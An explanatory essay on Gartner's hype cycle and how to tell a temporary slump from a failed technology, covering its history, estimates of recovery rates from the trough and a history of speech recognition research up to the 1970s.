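# Technology hype cycles and how to tell a temporary slump from a failed technology

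## What the hype cycle claims and what counts as failure

The hype cycle is a model of how expectations of a new technology change over time. Gartner, an American company that sells research and advice to technology buyers, introduced it in 1995 and draws it as a single line. Expectations shoot up after an early breakthrough, collapse when the first products disappoint, then partly recover as people work out what the technology is good for. Gartner publishes many versions each year, with different technologies at different points along the line. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, an interview with Gartner's Mark Raskino, reports 90 charts and 1,963 entries for a single year. Gartner (2026) published its latest chart for artificial intelligence in October.

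The hype cycle matters most during a slump. Its curve rises again after what Gartner calls the Trough of Disillusionment, so supporters of a technology in the trough can cite the curve and advise patience. Sometimes they are right. Whether the curve supports their advice depends on what it measures and what outcome would count against it.

### Publicity first, usefulness later

The central observation is older than Gartner's version. Fosdick (1992), in *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, drew two curves for managers of corporate computing departments, showing a technology's publicity peaking well before its usefulness. The "usability curve" tracks how useful the technology is to such departments as it matures and eventually declines. Fosdick proposed to gauge publicity from trade-press articles, conferences, analysts' talk and the vocabulary of vendors' advertisements.

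Fosdick's clearest example is DB2, IBM's database program. IBM announced it in 1983 and released it in 1985, but by Fosdick's account it became usable only in 1987. By 1990 it dominated the market for databases on IBM's large mainframes. The press was most excited between 1983 and 1985, when hardly anyone could do useful work with the product, and had moved on by the time 6,000 sites ran it. Fosdick put this down to incentives, which apply whether or not a technology is any good. Magazines need headlines, and analysts earn more from talks about trends than from talks about mature products. Vendors have to match the current buzzwords, and engineers tend to overrate whatever they are working on.

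Fosdick acknowledged that he could not verify the curves quantitatively and had based them on the histories of a few well-known software products. He also drew the usability curve for a technology "that succeeds in mainstream IS" (information systems, meaning corporate computing). Because he assumed that usefulness would eventually rise, the article is not evidence that hyped technologies usually become useful.

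Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, drew the idea as a single line with named stages in a 1995 report, *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*. Accounts differ on how much she relied on Fosdick's work. Fosdick says Gartner took over his concept, often without crediting him. Raskino told The Irish Times that Fenn had noticed technologies gaining coverage, dropping out of sight and reappearing a year or two later. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) credits Fosdick "and others" with noticing that hype comes before maturity.

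The chart's purpose also changed. In interviews used in *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams's (2026) study of the business of technology forecasting, Fenn described the early chart as a warning to buyers. Their chapter *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* traces how it later became a guide to timing, with the trough as a possible time to buy. A warning against buying at the peak requires only the left half of the curve to be right, but advice to buy in the trough requires the right half to be right as well.

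### Five phases and three speeds

Linden and Fenn attached markers to each phase, which makes their report more useful than the bare drawing.

| Phase | Products | Press and investors | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Trigger | Laboratory prototypes; typically no usable products | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity and perhaps some early venture capital | None |
| Peak of Inflated Expectations | First-generation products, expensive and hard to use | Many start-ups; mass coverage, then the first bad press | Almost none |
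| Trough of Disillusionment | Suppliers revise early products after trials | Coverage fades; suppliers merge or fail; some later investors buy in cheaply | Under 5% |
| Slope of Enlightenment | Second- and third-generation products, with better tools | Suppliers raise money for marketing and sales | From under 5% towards 30% |
| Plateau of Productivity | Products that work out of the box | A surrounding market of related products and services | About 30%, and rising fast |

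The percentages are shares of the technology's target audience, not of the public. Linden and Fenn's example is mesh networking, which mattered mainly to operators of wireless networks and could reach its plateau without most people hearing of it. They also allow the target audience to change along the way, which makes the 30% mark less strict, because a technology can reach it when its audience shrinks.

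The table draws on two older curves. The performance S-curve plots how well a technology works. Performance improves slowly while engineers barely understand the technology, then quickly, and then levels off near its limits. The adoption curve plots the share of potential users who have adopted it. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) traces the standard version to Everett Rogers's 1962 book, which sorts people by how early they adopt: innovators, early adopters, early majority, late majority and laggards. In such models, adoption spreads largely by imitation, as satisfied users persuade others.

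Simple arithmetic shows why early adoption is hard to interpret. Suppose adoption follows the logistic curve, a common mathematical form of the S-curve. If *p* is the share of the audience that has adopted, growth at any moment is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). Growth peaks when *p* is 50%. At 30%, it is already 84% of that maximum, which fits Gartner's description of the plateau as the start of the surge. At 5%, it is only 19%. So even a healthy technology adds few users per year while it is in the trough, and low use at that stage is weak evidence either way. Shi and Herniman make the related point that the adoption curve has little or no predictive power before anyone has adopted, a gap the hype cycle was supposed to fill.

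Linden and Fenn describe three speeds at which technologies move through the hype cycle. "Fast-track" technologies take two to four years, and some, such as text messaging, skip the peak and trough because they are simple, valuable and run on equipment that people already have. "Normal" ones take five to eight years. "Long-fuse" technologies, such as e-mail and the internet, take one or two decades. The warning signs of a long fuse include a science-fiction fascination far ahead of what the technology can do, dependence on new infrastructure or basic science, unsettled regulation, and a shortage of people with the right skills.

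Gartner's later figures differ from these. Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), the Chinese-language abstract of a chart for artificial intelligence, notes generally that an innovation often takes three to five years. Raskino told The Irish Times that it takes 10 to 30 years, and gave the example of customer relationship management (tracking a firm's dealings with its customers), which took about 20. Perhaps the starting points differ. A technology eight years along is overdue by the 2025 figure but still early by the upper end of Raskino's range, so an investor cannot use the model alone to decide when to stop waiting.

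### What the vertical axis measures

Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where to place each technology on the hype cycle. Linden and Fenn explain that the analysts rely mainly on the level of hype early on, because there is little else to go by. Later, the analysts give more weight to maturity, performance and adoption. Raskino listed stock-market activity, media citations and client enquiries among the inputs.

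One objection to this procedure is that the line seems to measure publicity on the left and adoption on the right. CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* describes two curves, a bell for hype and an S for maturity, which Gartner joins without giving any mathematical relation between them. Raskino similarly describes a wave of social excitement followed by growing use.

A toy formula shows why a technology's presence in the trough doesn't indicate whether it will recover. The height of the hype curve is *E*(*t*) = *h*(*t*) + *m*(*t*), where *h* is a burst of excitement that dies away and *m* is real use, which starts near zero and may or may not grow. (Gartner publishes no such formula.) In the early years *m* contributes almost nothing, so the curve rises and falls with *h*. If the technology works, *m* then grows and the curve climbs again, but if it never finds users, both stay near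 zero. The curves for the two cases are practically identical down to the bottom of the trough, so telling them apart requires looking directly for early signs of *m*.

According to Gartner text that CIO Wiki reproduces, Gartner changed the label on the hype cycle's vertical axis from "visibility" to "expectations" in 2009, partly because a technology in the trough can be highly visible through bad press. Expectations are at least a single quantity, and they can fall for bad reasons and rise again for good ones. But the new label improves the definition more than the measurement, as long as analysts infer expectations from buzz in one phase and from sales in another. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) examines the two underlying theories and proposes a mathematical model that would let Gartner quantify its analyses. *Semantic Web and Software Agents*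 (2025) still describes the link between the hype curve and the S-curve as only sketched in the literature.

### Gartner's own exceptions

Linden and Fenn called the sequence of overenthusiasm and disillusionment inevitable, but not the final climb, which defenders of struggling technologies sometimes treat as a law. Their report has a section on technologies that don't follow the expected recovery.

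"Phoenix" technologies cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment, usually because of slow progress on a fundamental problem of method. Artificial intelligence and biometrics were examples in 2003. "Ghost" technologies, such as interactive television, basically work but lack enough interested users or a business case, and they may stay in the trough for years. Extinct technologies disappear before the plateau, typically because a competitor overtakes them, as digital high-definition television overtook analogue. Embedded technologies stop being a separate category and become features of other products. Niche technologies end up in a much smaller market than the hype suggested. Linden and Fenn's examples are virtual reality and expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules to imitate a specialist's judgement).

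Gartner was honest to list these outcomes, but the list makes the model very hard to refute, because it has a label for a technology that climbs, circles, stalls, vanishes, dissolves into something else or shrinks. The labels can also change. Linden and Fenn noted that ghosts and niche technologies may re-emerge, and one of their ghosts, video on demand, is now an ordinary way to watch television. The report gives no rule for telling which label will apply to a technology still in the trough. Linden and Fenn recommended the hype cycle as an educational tool and pointed companies to other methods for ranking their options.

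### Attention, investment and use

Much confusion about slumps comes from treating attention, investment and use as one thing, when one can rise for years while another falls. Press coverage and conference programmes reflect attention, while share prices and venture funding reflect investment. Use is the number of people or firms who rely on the technology.

The dot-com crash is the standard example of share prices collapsing while use of a technology grew. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq, an American share index weighted heavily towards internet companies, lost more than three quarters of its value, but the number of people online kept rising every year. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% from their peak, while its sales grew throughout. Investors had paid too much for internet companies, but they were right that people would want to shop and read online, so the fall in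 share prices did not mean the internet had failed.

According to Supply Chain Movement's *Mastering the Hype Cycle*, Fenn and Raskino used Amazon's share-price graph in their book on the hype cycle to argue that the curve is more than a concept. The graph has roughly the right shape, but it records investment in one company that survived. Pets.com, an online pet shop that closed in November 2000, had a similar rise and fall but no recovery. In text reproduced by CIO Wiki, Gartner also counts its 1999 e-business chart as a successful forecast of both the crash and the later return to normality. The forecast does count as a success, but it is one chart picked out afterwards from many, so it is little evidence of how often the others were right.

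Attention is also a poor measure of use. Coverage of DB2 faded because the product had become ordinary, but coverage also fades when a product fails. Bankruptcies are ambiguous too. Linden and Fenn expect many suppliers to fail or merge in the trough even when the technology later recovers. They also expect some investors to buy in then, because shares in the surviving suppliers are cheap. Of the three quantities, use is the only direct evidence of whether a technology does what its promoters said it would.

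### Trough, failure and niche survival

A trough is a period of low expectations and investment after a peak. The definition doesn't imply that recovery follows, and Gartner accepts this. An analyst in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* says that some technologies enter the trough and never come out, and Raskino put the share that reach the plateau at about 40%. The definition also doesn't refer to use, so the internet was in a trough in 2001 even though its audience was growing.

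A technology fails when it does not reach the use its promoters claimed for it, within a stated time and for a stated purpose. If any of these conditions is missing, two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts without either being wrong.

A technology can be at different points on the hype cycle for different purposes. In 2003, Linden and Fenn could place speech recognition on the Slope of Enlightenment in call centres and in the Trough of Disillusionment on the desktop, so there was no single answer to whether it was recovering.

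Whether a technology counts as a failure depends just as much on the claim it is judged against. Fosdick recalled that in the early 1980s, analysts and vendors announced that the UNIX operating system would take over business computing by the end of the decade. By then UNIX had become perfectly suitable for business, with better security and proper administration tools, but in 1992 Fosdick was still waiting for the promised market share. UNIX had met the claim that companies could run serious work on it, but not the claim that it would take over by the late 1980s.

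Promoters leave out the deadline more often than any other part of a claim. Without one, no technology can be judged a failure, because its supporters can always say that it is still in the trough. Video on demand had missed its early promises by 2003, but with a deadline of 2020 it is a clear success. Both verdicts are correct, but the earlier one mattered more to anyone who had invested in the 1990s and needed the money back.

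Niche survival, meaning lasting use in a market far smaller than the one promised, falls between success and failure. Fosdick's example is expert systems, which were supposed to replace programmers but became one more tool for them. Gartner's scheme tends not to separate this outcome from success, since Linden and Fenn let the height of the plateau vary with the size of the market. Raskino's example of radio-frequency tags shows the difficulty of classifying such cases. The early hype covered a huge variety of uses, but the ones that lasted, such as tracking goods in warehouses and shops, are a good business in a much narrower range.

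A technology should be judged by the specific claim that drew in customers and capital, not by the most extreme claim anyone made for it. Promoters often exaggerate, so a test based on their most extreme claims could fail nearly every technology. Choosing the right claim takes judgement, and two careful people may choose differently, but they can at least see what they disagree about.

Finally, name changes make failures harder to count. Raskino observed that a technology sometimes changes its name on the way out of the trough, especially after a bad first reputation. Software that companies rent over a network did poorly under the initials ASP and well as "software as a service". Customers were paying for the same thing under both names, so it is better to count this as one technology that took longer than its first promoters expected than as one failure and one success.

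## How often technologies recover from a slump

Estimating how often technologies recover from a slump requires a list made before anyone knew how they would turn out. People remember the technologies they still use and forget the rest, so a list made from memory would suffer from survivor bias and make recovery look more common than it is. Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies are the obvious source, since its analysts named the technologies and placed them on the chart at the time.

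### Counts from Gartner's charts

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) after looking for a retrospective on the charts and finding nothing useful. The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, had varied outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, is now so ordinary that people rarely remark on it. Emergent computing has largely been forgotten. Speech recognition seemed close to maturity but took decades longer to get there.

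Mullany analysed every emerging-technologies chart from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the median technology "doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". He thought the curve feels right anyway because of survivor bias and hindsight bias, in which people unconsciously improve their memory of what they once predicted. The blog post *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* reproduces the passage with his conclusion, and David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of cryptocurrencies, also quotes his explanation.

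Mullany's conclusion is about whether technologies follow the hype cycle's curve, and is easily mistaken for a recovery rate. A technology that becomes popular without ever slumping departs from the curve just as much as one that slumps and never recovers.

In an academic test published the same year, *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence that technologies pass through a peak, a disappointment and a recovery. They reported "incongruences". For instance, some technologies appeared on the plateau without having passed through the earlier phases, as the blog post *Gartner’s Hype Cycle as myth* (2021) points out. The post takes "incongruences" to be a polite way of saying "b.s.", which seems hasty. The sudden arrivals are evidence against the model only if those technologies never had any hype. Gartner's analysts may instead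 have overlooked them during their hype, which would be a flaw in the records.

Dedehayir and Steinert suggested looking for hype in other data, such as surges in patents or research spending. Summarising this proposal, Shi and Herniman add that different groups may have different peaks. Early adopters pay more attention to technical publications and late adopters to the mainstream press, so engineers may be disappointed with a technology before the public has heard of it.

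The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) comes closest to giving a recovery rate. It extends Mullany's work with Gartner's data and its own calculations, and estimates that "maybe a fifth" of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Of the technologies that fall into the trough, it estimates that six in ten do not rise again.

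The estimate of a fifth is a share of all technologies, whereas the 40% is a share of only those that enter the trough. If every recovery ends in widespread adoption, the two estimates together imply that about half of all technologies enter the trough (0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5). The other half either catch on without a slump or never get as far as one. For someone holding shares in a technology that is already in the trough, 40% is therefore the right starting estimate.

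Mark Raskino's estimate for Gartner, from the interview in The Irish Times, has yet another denominator.

| Source | Technologies considered | Estimated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist | All those it traced | About 20% complete the full cycle |
| The Economist | Those that fell into the trough | About 40% rise again |
| Raskino, in The Irish Times | All those Gartner tracks | About 40% reach the plateau, by any route |

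The two figures of 40% agree only by coincidence, since Raskino's includes technologies that never slumped. The estimates are still compatible. If 20% of technologies complete the full cycle and 40% reach the plateau, then about half of those that reach the plateau do so without completing the full cycle. The Economist also found that many technologies become widely used without going through the hype cycle's rise and slump.

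### Why the estimates are soft

Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that it is hard to say much definitively from "vibe-based data". The magazine's column does not give the number of technologies counted or the rule for calling one recovered. If 50 technologies had entered the trough and 40% had recovered, sampling error would give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 54%, even if the 50 were a random sample and none had been misjudged.

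The charts are a patchy record. When a name disappears, the technology may have died, matured or merged with another, or Gartner's analysts may have lost interest. Gerard notes that "Smartphone" appeared on the Slope of Enlightenment in 2006, apparently without ever having been at the peak. Renaming also makes technologies harder to track, as when ASP became software as a service. Even steady movement along the curve may mean little. One experienced Gartner analyst told Pollock and Williams, for their book *After Hype*, that less experienced colleagues tend to move technologies forward every year, some without real evidence that adoption has grown.

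Someone also has to decide what happened to each technology, and careful people disagree. The Economist says cloud computing (renting computers over the internet) rose in a fairly straight line, "with no euphoria and no bust". But Raskino told The Irish Times that it was at the very top of the hype cycle's Peak of Inflated Expectations, and he worried that its vague name was making it stall.

Solar power is also hard to classify. The Economist puts it in the same group as cloud computing, which is right as a description of use, since the world's solar capacity kept growing. But investors fared worse. Solyndra, an American maker of solar panels, went bankrupt in 2011, and its German competitor Q-Cells followed in 2012. Whether a coder finds a trough therefore depends on whether they look at share prices or installed capacity.

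How to classify 3D printing depends on which promise it is judged by. The Economist lists it among the technologies that have not come back, and mentions the speculation that everyone would have a printer at home. That promise failed, but factories do use 3D printers, often under the name "additive manufacturing", a term Raskino had already noticed people adopting. Someone classifying outcomes could fairly record a failure in the home and niche survival in industry, but a count with one row per technology allows only one result.

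The most serious error probably comes from counting unfinished cases as failures. Suppose five technologies fall into the trough at the end of every year for 20 years, and three of every five recover after eight years. The true recovery rate is 60%. At the end of year 20, however, only the 60 technologies that fell in during the first 12 years have had time to recover, and 36 of them have done so. Counting everything still in the trough as a failure therefore gives a recovery rate of 36%, which is close to The Economist's estimate. If recovery took 15 years, the same method would give 15%.

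The Economist's journalists acknowledged that technologies that have not come back might still do so, adding "(or at least not yet)", but they left this qualification out of their estimate that six in ten "do not rise again". A count made in 2010 would probably have classed speech recognition, which was on the 1995 chart, as a failure.

Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and their standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. To apply it to technologies, let *n*ᵢ be the number still in the trough and under observation in year *i* after the slump, and *d*ᵢ the number that recover that year. The estimated chance of still being in the trough after *t* years is the product of the terms (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) up to year *t*. In the example, no technology recovers until year eight, when 36 of the remaining 60 do. The chance of still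 being in the trough is then 1 − 36/60, or 40%, which gives the correct recovery rate of 60%.

The estimator assumes that technologies that drop out of the data resemble those that remain. This is reasonable for technologies that entered the trough recently, but not for those that Gartner's analysts removed from the chart, because the analysts presumably had a reason. Someone would have to look up each missing technology to find out what became of it.

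Unfinished cases and renaming make recovery look rarer than it is, while survivorship bias and generous standards for success make it look more common. None of the three tests separates these effects. For a technology already in the trough, 40% is a defensible base rate, but the true rate could be 30% or 60%.

Gartner acknowledges that some technologies fail. An analyst in its video on the hype cycle says the company regularly asks whether a technology in the trough has gone away, become obsolete or folded into something else. The 2018 edition of Gartner's guide to the charts, which Gerard quotes, labels such cases "obsolete before plateau".

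This answers the charge that Gartner promises recovery to every technology, but not the narrower complaint in *Gartner's Hype Cycle as myth* that the famous drawing shows only one path, with no way for a technology to drop out. People who know only the drawing will not learn from it that technologies fail. According to Gartner, its analysts make the judgements needed to calculate a base rate. If Gartner published what became of every innovation it has tracked, including those that left the charts, that record would be better evidence than any outsider's count.

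### What happens after the hype

Counts of which technologies recovered don't show what people did during the slump. Case studies are more useful for this, and researchers have closely studied stationary fuel cells, which supply buildings or power networks instead of vehicles. A fuel cell makes electricity from a chemical reaction, usually between hydrogen and oxygen, without burning the fuel.

Enthusiasm for stationary fuel cells peaked in 2001 and expectations then fell sharply, but development work continued largely as before. This was probably because people still held the broader beliefs that made fuel cells seem worth having, such as the belief that energy supply must change. The field had also begun to build institutions that made each participant's work more useful to the others, as shared standards or research networks can, and this probably helped too. Konrad, Markard and colleagues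 (2012), in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, found that some kinds of organisation were more sensitive than others to these swings in expectations.

Stationary fuel cells are evidence that development can continue after enthusiasm collapses. That is mildly good news for a technology in a slump, but it is not a recovery, because engineers can spend decades improving something that few people buy. The fuel cell case provides no evidence about how often customers eventually follow.

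Hydrogen cars, which use fuel cells to drive an electric motor, had a more public disappointment. Daimler had talked of selling them in 2004, and Honda, Toyota and General Motors also made statements. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012) describes two races that followed, one to innovate and a rhetorical one to raise expectations. The disappointment mostly affected places where nobody had turned the high expectations into stable institutions and long-term commitments. This suggests checking, during a slump, whether anyone is still bound by a contract, a standard or a funding programme.

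Hydrogen cars also needed a network of hydrogen filling stations, while hybrid cars could use existing petrol stations. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) compared the two and concluded that people have a strong incentive to raise expectations when an innovation depends on new infrastructure. The amount of hype may therefore depend more on how many other parties have to join than on how good the technology is. For the same reason, the average across all technologies on Gartner's charts is a poor base rate for hydrogen cars. Other technologies that needed new infrastructure would be a better comparison, although there are fewer of them.

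Hype does not have a standard shape. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) found different patterns in internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which need less extreme cold than older superconductors to carry current without resistance. Their longer histories also differed. Internet calls became ordinary. Gene therapy fell into a long slump after a volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in an American trial in 1999. In 2010 it would have been tempting to count it as a failure, but in 2017 American regulators approved the first gene therapy for an inherited disease. High-temperature superconductors, which physicists discovered in 1986, have found specialised uses but have not rebuilt the power grid as enthusiasts hoped.

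Alkemade and Suurs counted statements instead of products. According to Shi and Herniman, they identified several thousand public expressions of expectation about Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of hype in all three technologies they studied. Shi and Herniman complain that most studies of hype use patents, press coverage or web searches to confirm that it exists, but explain little about why it rises and falls. These studies also can't be used to estimate how often technologies recover, because researchers choose technologies whose hype was conspicuous enough to study. Even a large collection of cases would not be a fair sample.

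### Whether expectations help to create the outcome

Sociologists of expectations think that investors' guesses about a technology's prospects change those prospects. According to the summary of a fuel cell project that Austria's science fund, FWF, supported from 2007 to 2010, expectations guide companies' strategies, justify spending, motivate people to enter a field and coordinate groups that would otherwise act separately. Van Lente and colleagues call this the "performative force" of expectations.

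A small model shows when coordination matters. Suppose carmakers, fuel suppliers and others must each decide whether to commit to hydrogen. Committing costs each one *c* and brings in *b* × *n*, where *n* is the share of the rest who also commit. Each will commit if it expects *b* × *n* to exceed *c*.

If *b* is greater than *c*, two outcomes can last: either everyone commits or nobody does, depending on what they expect the others to do. Hype can move the group to the better outcome, where everyone commits, and a slump can move it back, even if the technology doesn't change. But if *b* is less than *c*, committing loses money even when everybody does it, so hype only persuades more people to commit before they find this out.

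Investment can also leave something useful behind even when the investors do badly. The Economist gives the example of Britain's railway mania in the nineteenth century, when share prices crashed but the companies used the capital they had raised to build the track. In the 1990s, telecommunications firms spent billions on the fibre-optic cables that later carried the internet. Both examples show how hype can help, but a fair assessment would also need to include the bubbles that paid for things nobody wanted.

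*Gartner's Hype Cycle as myth* suggests that investors who see a technology entering the trough may withhold money and so deepen the slump. If that is right, the recovery rate depends partly on what investors believe, and a rate from years when many of them trusted the curve might not hold after they stopped trusting it.

Pollock and Williams end *After Hype* by proposing a new academic field, "Hype Studies", which would follow hype from the first claims to the eventual results without assuming in advance that it is true or false. They argue that analysts and other specialists have partly "tamed" hype since the dot-com crash by questioning vendors' claims and sorting new products into standard categories, so buyers can treat hype as information instead of noise. They accept that nobody has yet shown how far buyers' decisions have changed.

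They also criticise their predecessors in the sociology of expectations, who often assumed that promises would come true and said little about the gap between a promise and its result. One practical obstacle to studying this gap is that most funded research projects last two or three years, while a technology can stay in a trough for much longer.

Critics of hype think this is too generous. Gerard argues that promoters of blockchain use Gartner's curve to excuse failure, and that at the bottom of the trough they have no evidence the technology will recover. He wants them to point to working uses that could not have happened without blockchain. *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* finds the same flattering plot in academic theory. The post complains that in one popular model of how innovations spread, a hopeful young technology struggles against the established order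 until it wins its destined market dominance. This plot has no obvious place for innovations that fail on their merits.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Hype can bring in money and partners, so it helps most when a technology lacks them. It can fund research on an engineering problem, but that doesn't make the problem solvable, and it does very little for a product that people have tried and don't want. The critics' point holds in all these cases, because promoters have the same reason to sound confident whatever their technology lacks.

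Measuring how much hype helps is still hard, because a sociologist can attribute a technology's success to high expectations and its failure to their collapse. Comparing similar technologies that received different amounts of hype would be a better test, but a technology with more obstacles to overcome may also attract more hype. Hydrogen cars faced more obstacles than hybrids, which gave their promoters more reason to raise expectations. A simple comparison of the two could therefore make hype look harmful even if it had helped.

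## Speech recognition, 1952 to 2000

Speech recognition entered its first slump in 1969, ten years before Gartner was founded. It is a good test case because a leading engineer wrote down at the time why he thought the work was hopeless, and the next thirty years showed which of his reasons were sound.

### Audrey and template matching

In 1952 three engineers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built a machine that recognised spoken digits. They called it Audrey, short for Automatic Digit Recognizer. Its electronics filled a rack six feet high. Time magazine presented it as an "electronic telephone girl".

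Audrey worked by template matching. The circuit split the incoming sound into two frequency bands and tracked the strongest frequency in each, which gave every digit a characteristic pattern. Davis, Biddulph and Balashek explained that they stored one standard pattern for each of the ten digits and that the circuit matched each new sound to the closest one.

*Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits* (1952) reported that Audrey was 97% to 99% accurate for a single speaker. (*Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* (Spicer, 2021) gives 90%, but the engineers' own paper is the better authority.) At 97% accuracy, if errors are independent, Audrey would get a seven-digit phone number right about 81% of the time (0.97⁷), so nearly one call in five would go to the wrong number. Audrey also needed adjusting for each new voice. In 1955 Scientific American's *Ears for Computers* noted that it had some trouble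 with anyone who was not one of its designers.

Later engineers made template matching more flexible. Their programs compared each new word with a stored recording of every word in the vocabulary, stretching or squeezing the recordings to allow for fast and slow talkers. This worked acceptably for a few dozen words, spoken one at a time by a known speaker. Ordinary speech was much harder to recognize, because people leave no gaps between words and pronounce each sound differently depending on the sounds around it.

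### Pierce's letter

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. Pierce had supervised the team that developed the transistor. He had also chaired the committee whose 1966 report persuaded the American government to stop funding machine translation, so research funders took him seriously.

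Pierce's main technical argument was that people guess much of what they hear from what they know about the language and the subject. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a retrospective that borrows Pierce's title, repeats his example of a noisy train, where native English speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. Pierce concluded that a machine could not type out whatever people said unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English.

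He also complained that the research produced no firm knowledge for the next team to build on. By his account, the typical researcher started from an inspiration or an untested rule and built an elaborate system around it, which then did very little or failed for reasons nobody could identify. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment", a phrase quoted in *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's (2010) obituary of one of the field's pioneers.

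Pierce thought funders paid for speech recognition research because it was glamorous. He compared its appeal to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea, and remarked that nobody gives money carelessly to a plan for cutting the cost of soap by 10%. He thought the glamour blinded researchers as much as funders. He put the accuracy of more modest machines at about 95% with small vocabularies and few speakers, but saw no economically sound use for them when keyboards and punched cards worked well.

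John McCarthy, who ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford University, kept in his files a draft reply dated November 1969. The Stanford researchers conceded that transcribing speech into standard English often requires understanding it, but they said nobody yet knew how much a machine could transcribe from the sounds and grammar alone. Someone talking to a computer would also be talking about a limited subject, so the program could use what made sense in that context to work out what was said, as a human listener does. And most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type, so a working system would be useful.

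They partly accepted the criticism about wasted money and agreed that experimental results were often obscure, which they blamed partly on the youth of computer science. Their own best system recognised 100 words with 95% accuracy in real time, which they admitted was not good enough. They thought that computers ten times as powerful and a few more years of work might make it useful for limited jobs. They also accused Pierce of writing for funders while pretending to address researchers, and pointed out that he had already ended speech recognition work at his own laboratory.

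The two sides agreed more on the technical question than their tone suggests. Both expected that a machine would have to understand speech to transcribe it perfectly. They disagreed about how well it could do without understanding, and in 1969 neither side had the evidence to settle this.

Research at Bell Labs stopped for several years. Furui writes that it resumed with Fumitada Itakura, whom the Japanese telephone company NTT had sent over. *On the Recognition of Isolated Digits From a Large Telephone Customer Population* (1983), a Bell Labs paper still about digits, mentions "close to a decade" of research there, which suggests that the work restarted around 1973 or 1974.

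### ARPA's five-year programme

Liberman says that Pierce's letter had a devastating effect on American research. Still, in 1971 ARPA, the American defence department's research agency (later DARPA), began a five-year programme in "speech understanding". IEEE's *Speech Recognition*, a set of slides by an industry veteran, puts the programme's cost at $15 million.

ARPA had first asked a group of experts for a system that could handle 10,000 words from any number of speakers, in real time and with background noise, within three years. The experts refused and instead offered 1,000 words in five years, with artificial limits on what people could say. Bill Woods, who worked for one of the contractors, gave this account at a 1975 workshop, according to Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975).

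Woods also described an experiment relevant to Pierce's main argument. People tried to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a recording. From the spectrograms alone, they got about 25% of the sounds wrong, even though they could name several possibilities. When they could look up which words fitted their guesses and consider what the sentence might mean, they identified 96% of the words. So Pierce was right that the sound alone was not enough, but a vocabulary and some sense of likely sentences made up most of the difference.

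Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met ARPA's targets in September 1976. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, compared the two.

| | ARPA's target | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Connected, without pauses | Connected |
| Speakers | Many | Five, men and women |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | About a tenth of that |

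Harpy transcribed 91% of the test sentences without error and interpreted a few more correctly despite a wrong word. It stored a network of every sentence its grammar allowed, with the possible pronunciations of each word. It matched short segments of sound against stored templates and followed several routes through the network at once, dropping those that scored too far below the best. This pruning, called beam search, kept the computation manageable.

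Researchers usually measure such systems by word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser substitutes, deletes or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says "please send the grey tape to Boston" and the recogniser types "please send grey tape to to Austin". It has deleted "the", inserted an extra "to" and substituted "Austin" for "Boston". That makes three errors in seven words, a rate of 43%. The missing "the" counts as much as the wrong city, and the rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser inserts enough words.

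Harpy's word error rate on its 1,011-word task was 3%, but that figure depended heavily on the task's restrictions. On strings of digits, Reddy's team had error rates of 2% with templates for each speaker, 7% with one set for 20 speakers, and up to 11% over a telephone. Grammar mattered at least as much. Hearsay-II, a sister system at Carnegie Mellon, got 16% of sentences wrong with Harpy's simple grammar and 42% with a more complex one.

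Still, the programme had done what it promised, and the funding ended anyway. Ten months before Harpy's demonstration, ARPA's Major Carlstrom told the workshop that the programme would finish in another year. He said money was becoming very tight and ARPA would probably struggle to fund speech research at the same level. He did not complain about the results, and even said systems were reaching the point where people could demonstrate them.

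Harpy was also not close to being a product whose sales could replace ARPA's money. The allowance of 300 million instructions assumed a computer far faster than the ones available. According to IEEE's slides, Harpy ran 80 times slower than real time on the machines of the day, so a three-second request took four minutes. Its users had to keep to sentences that its grammar allowed.

### How hidden Markov models recognise speech

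Meanwhile, a group at IBM was treating speech recognition as a problem in communication theory. Jelinek (2009) writes in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that the group existed because IBM worried that customers might one day have all the computing power they needed, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use up a lot of it. Fred Jelinek, an information theorist on leave from Cornell University, took over the group in 1972.

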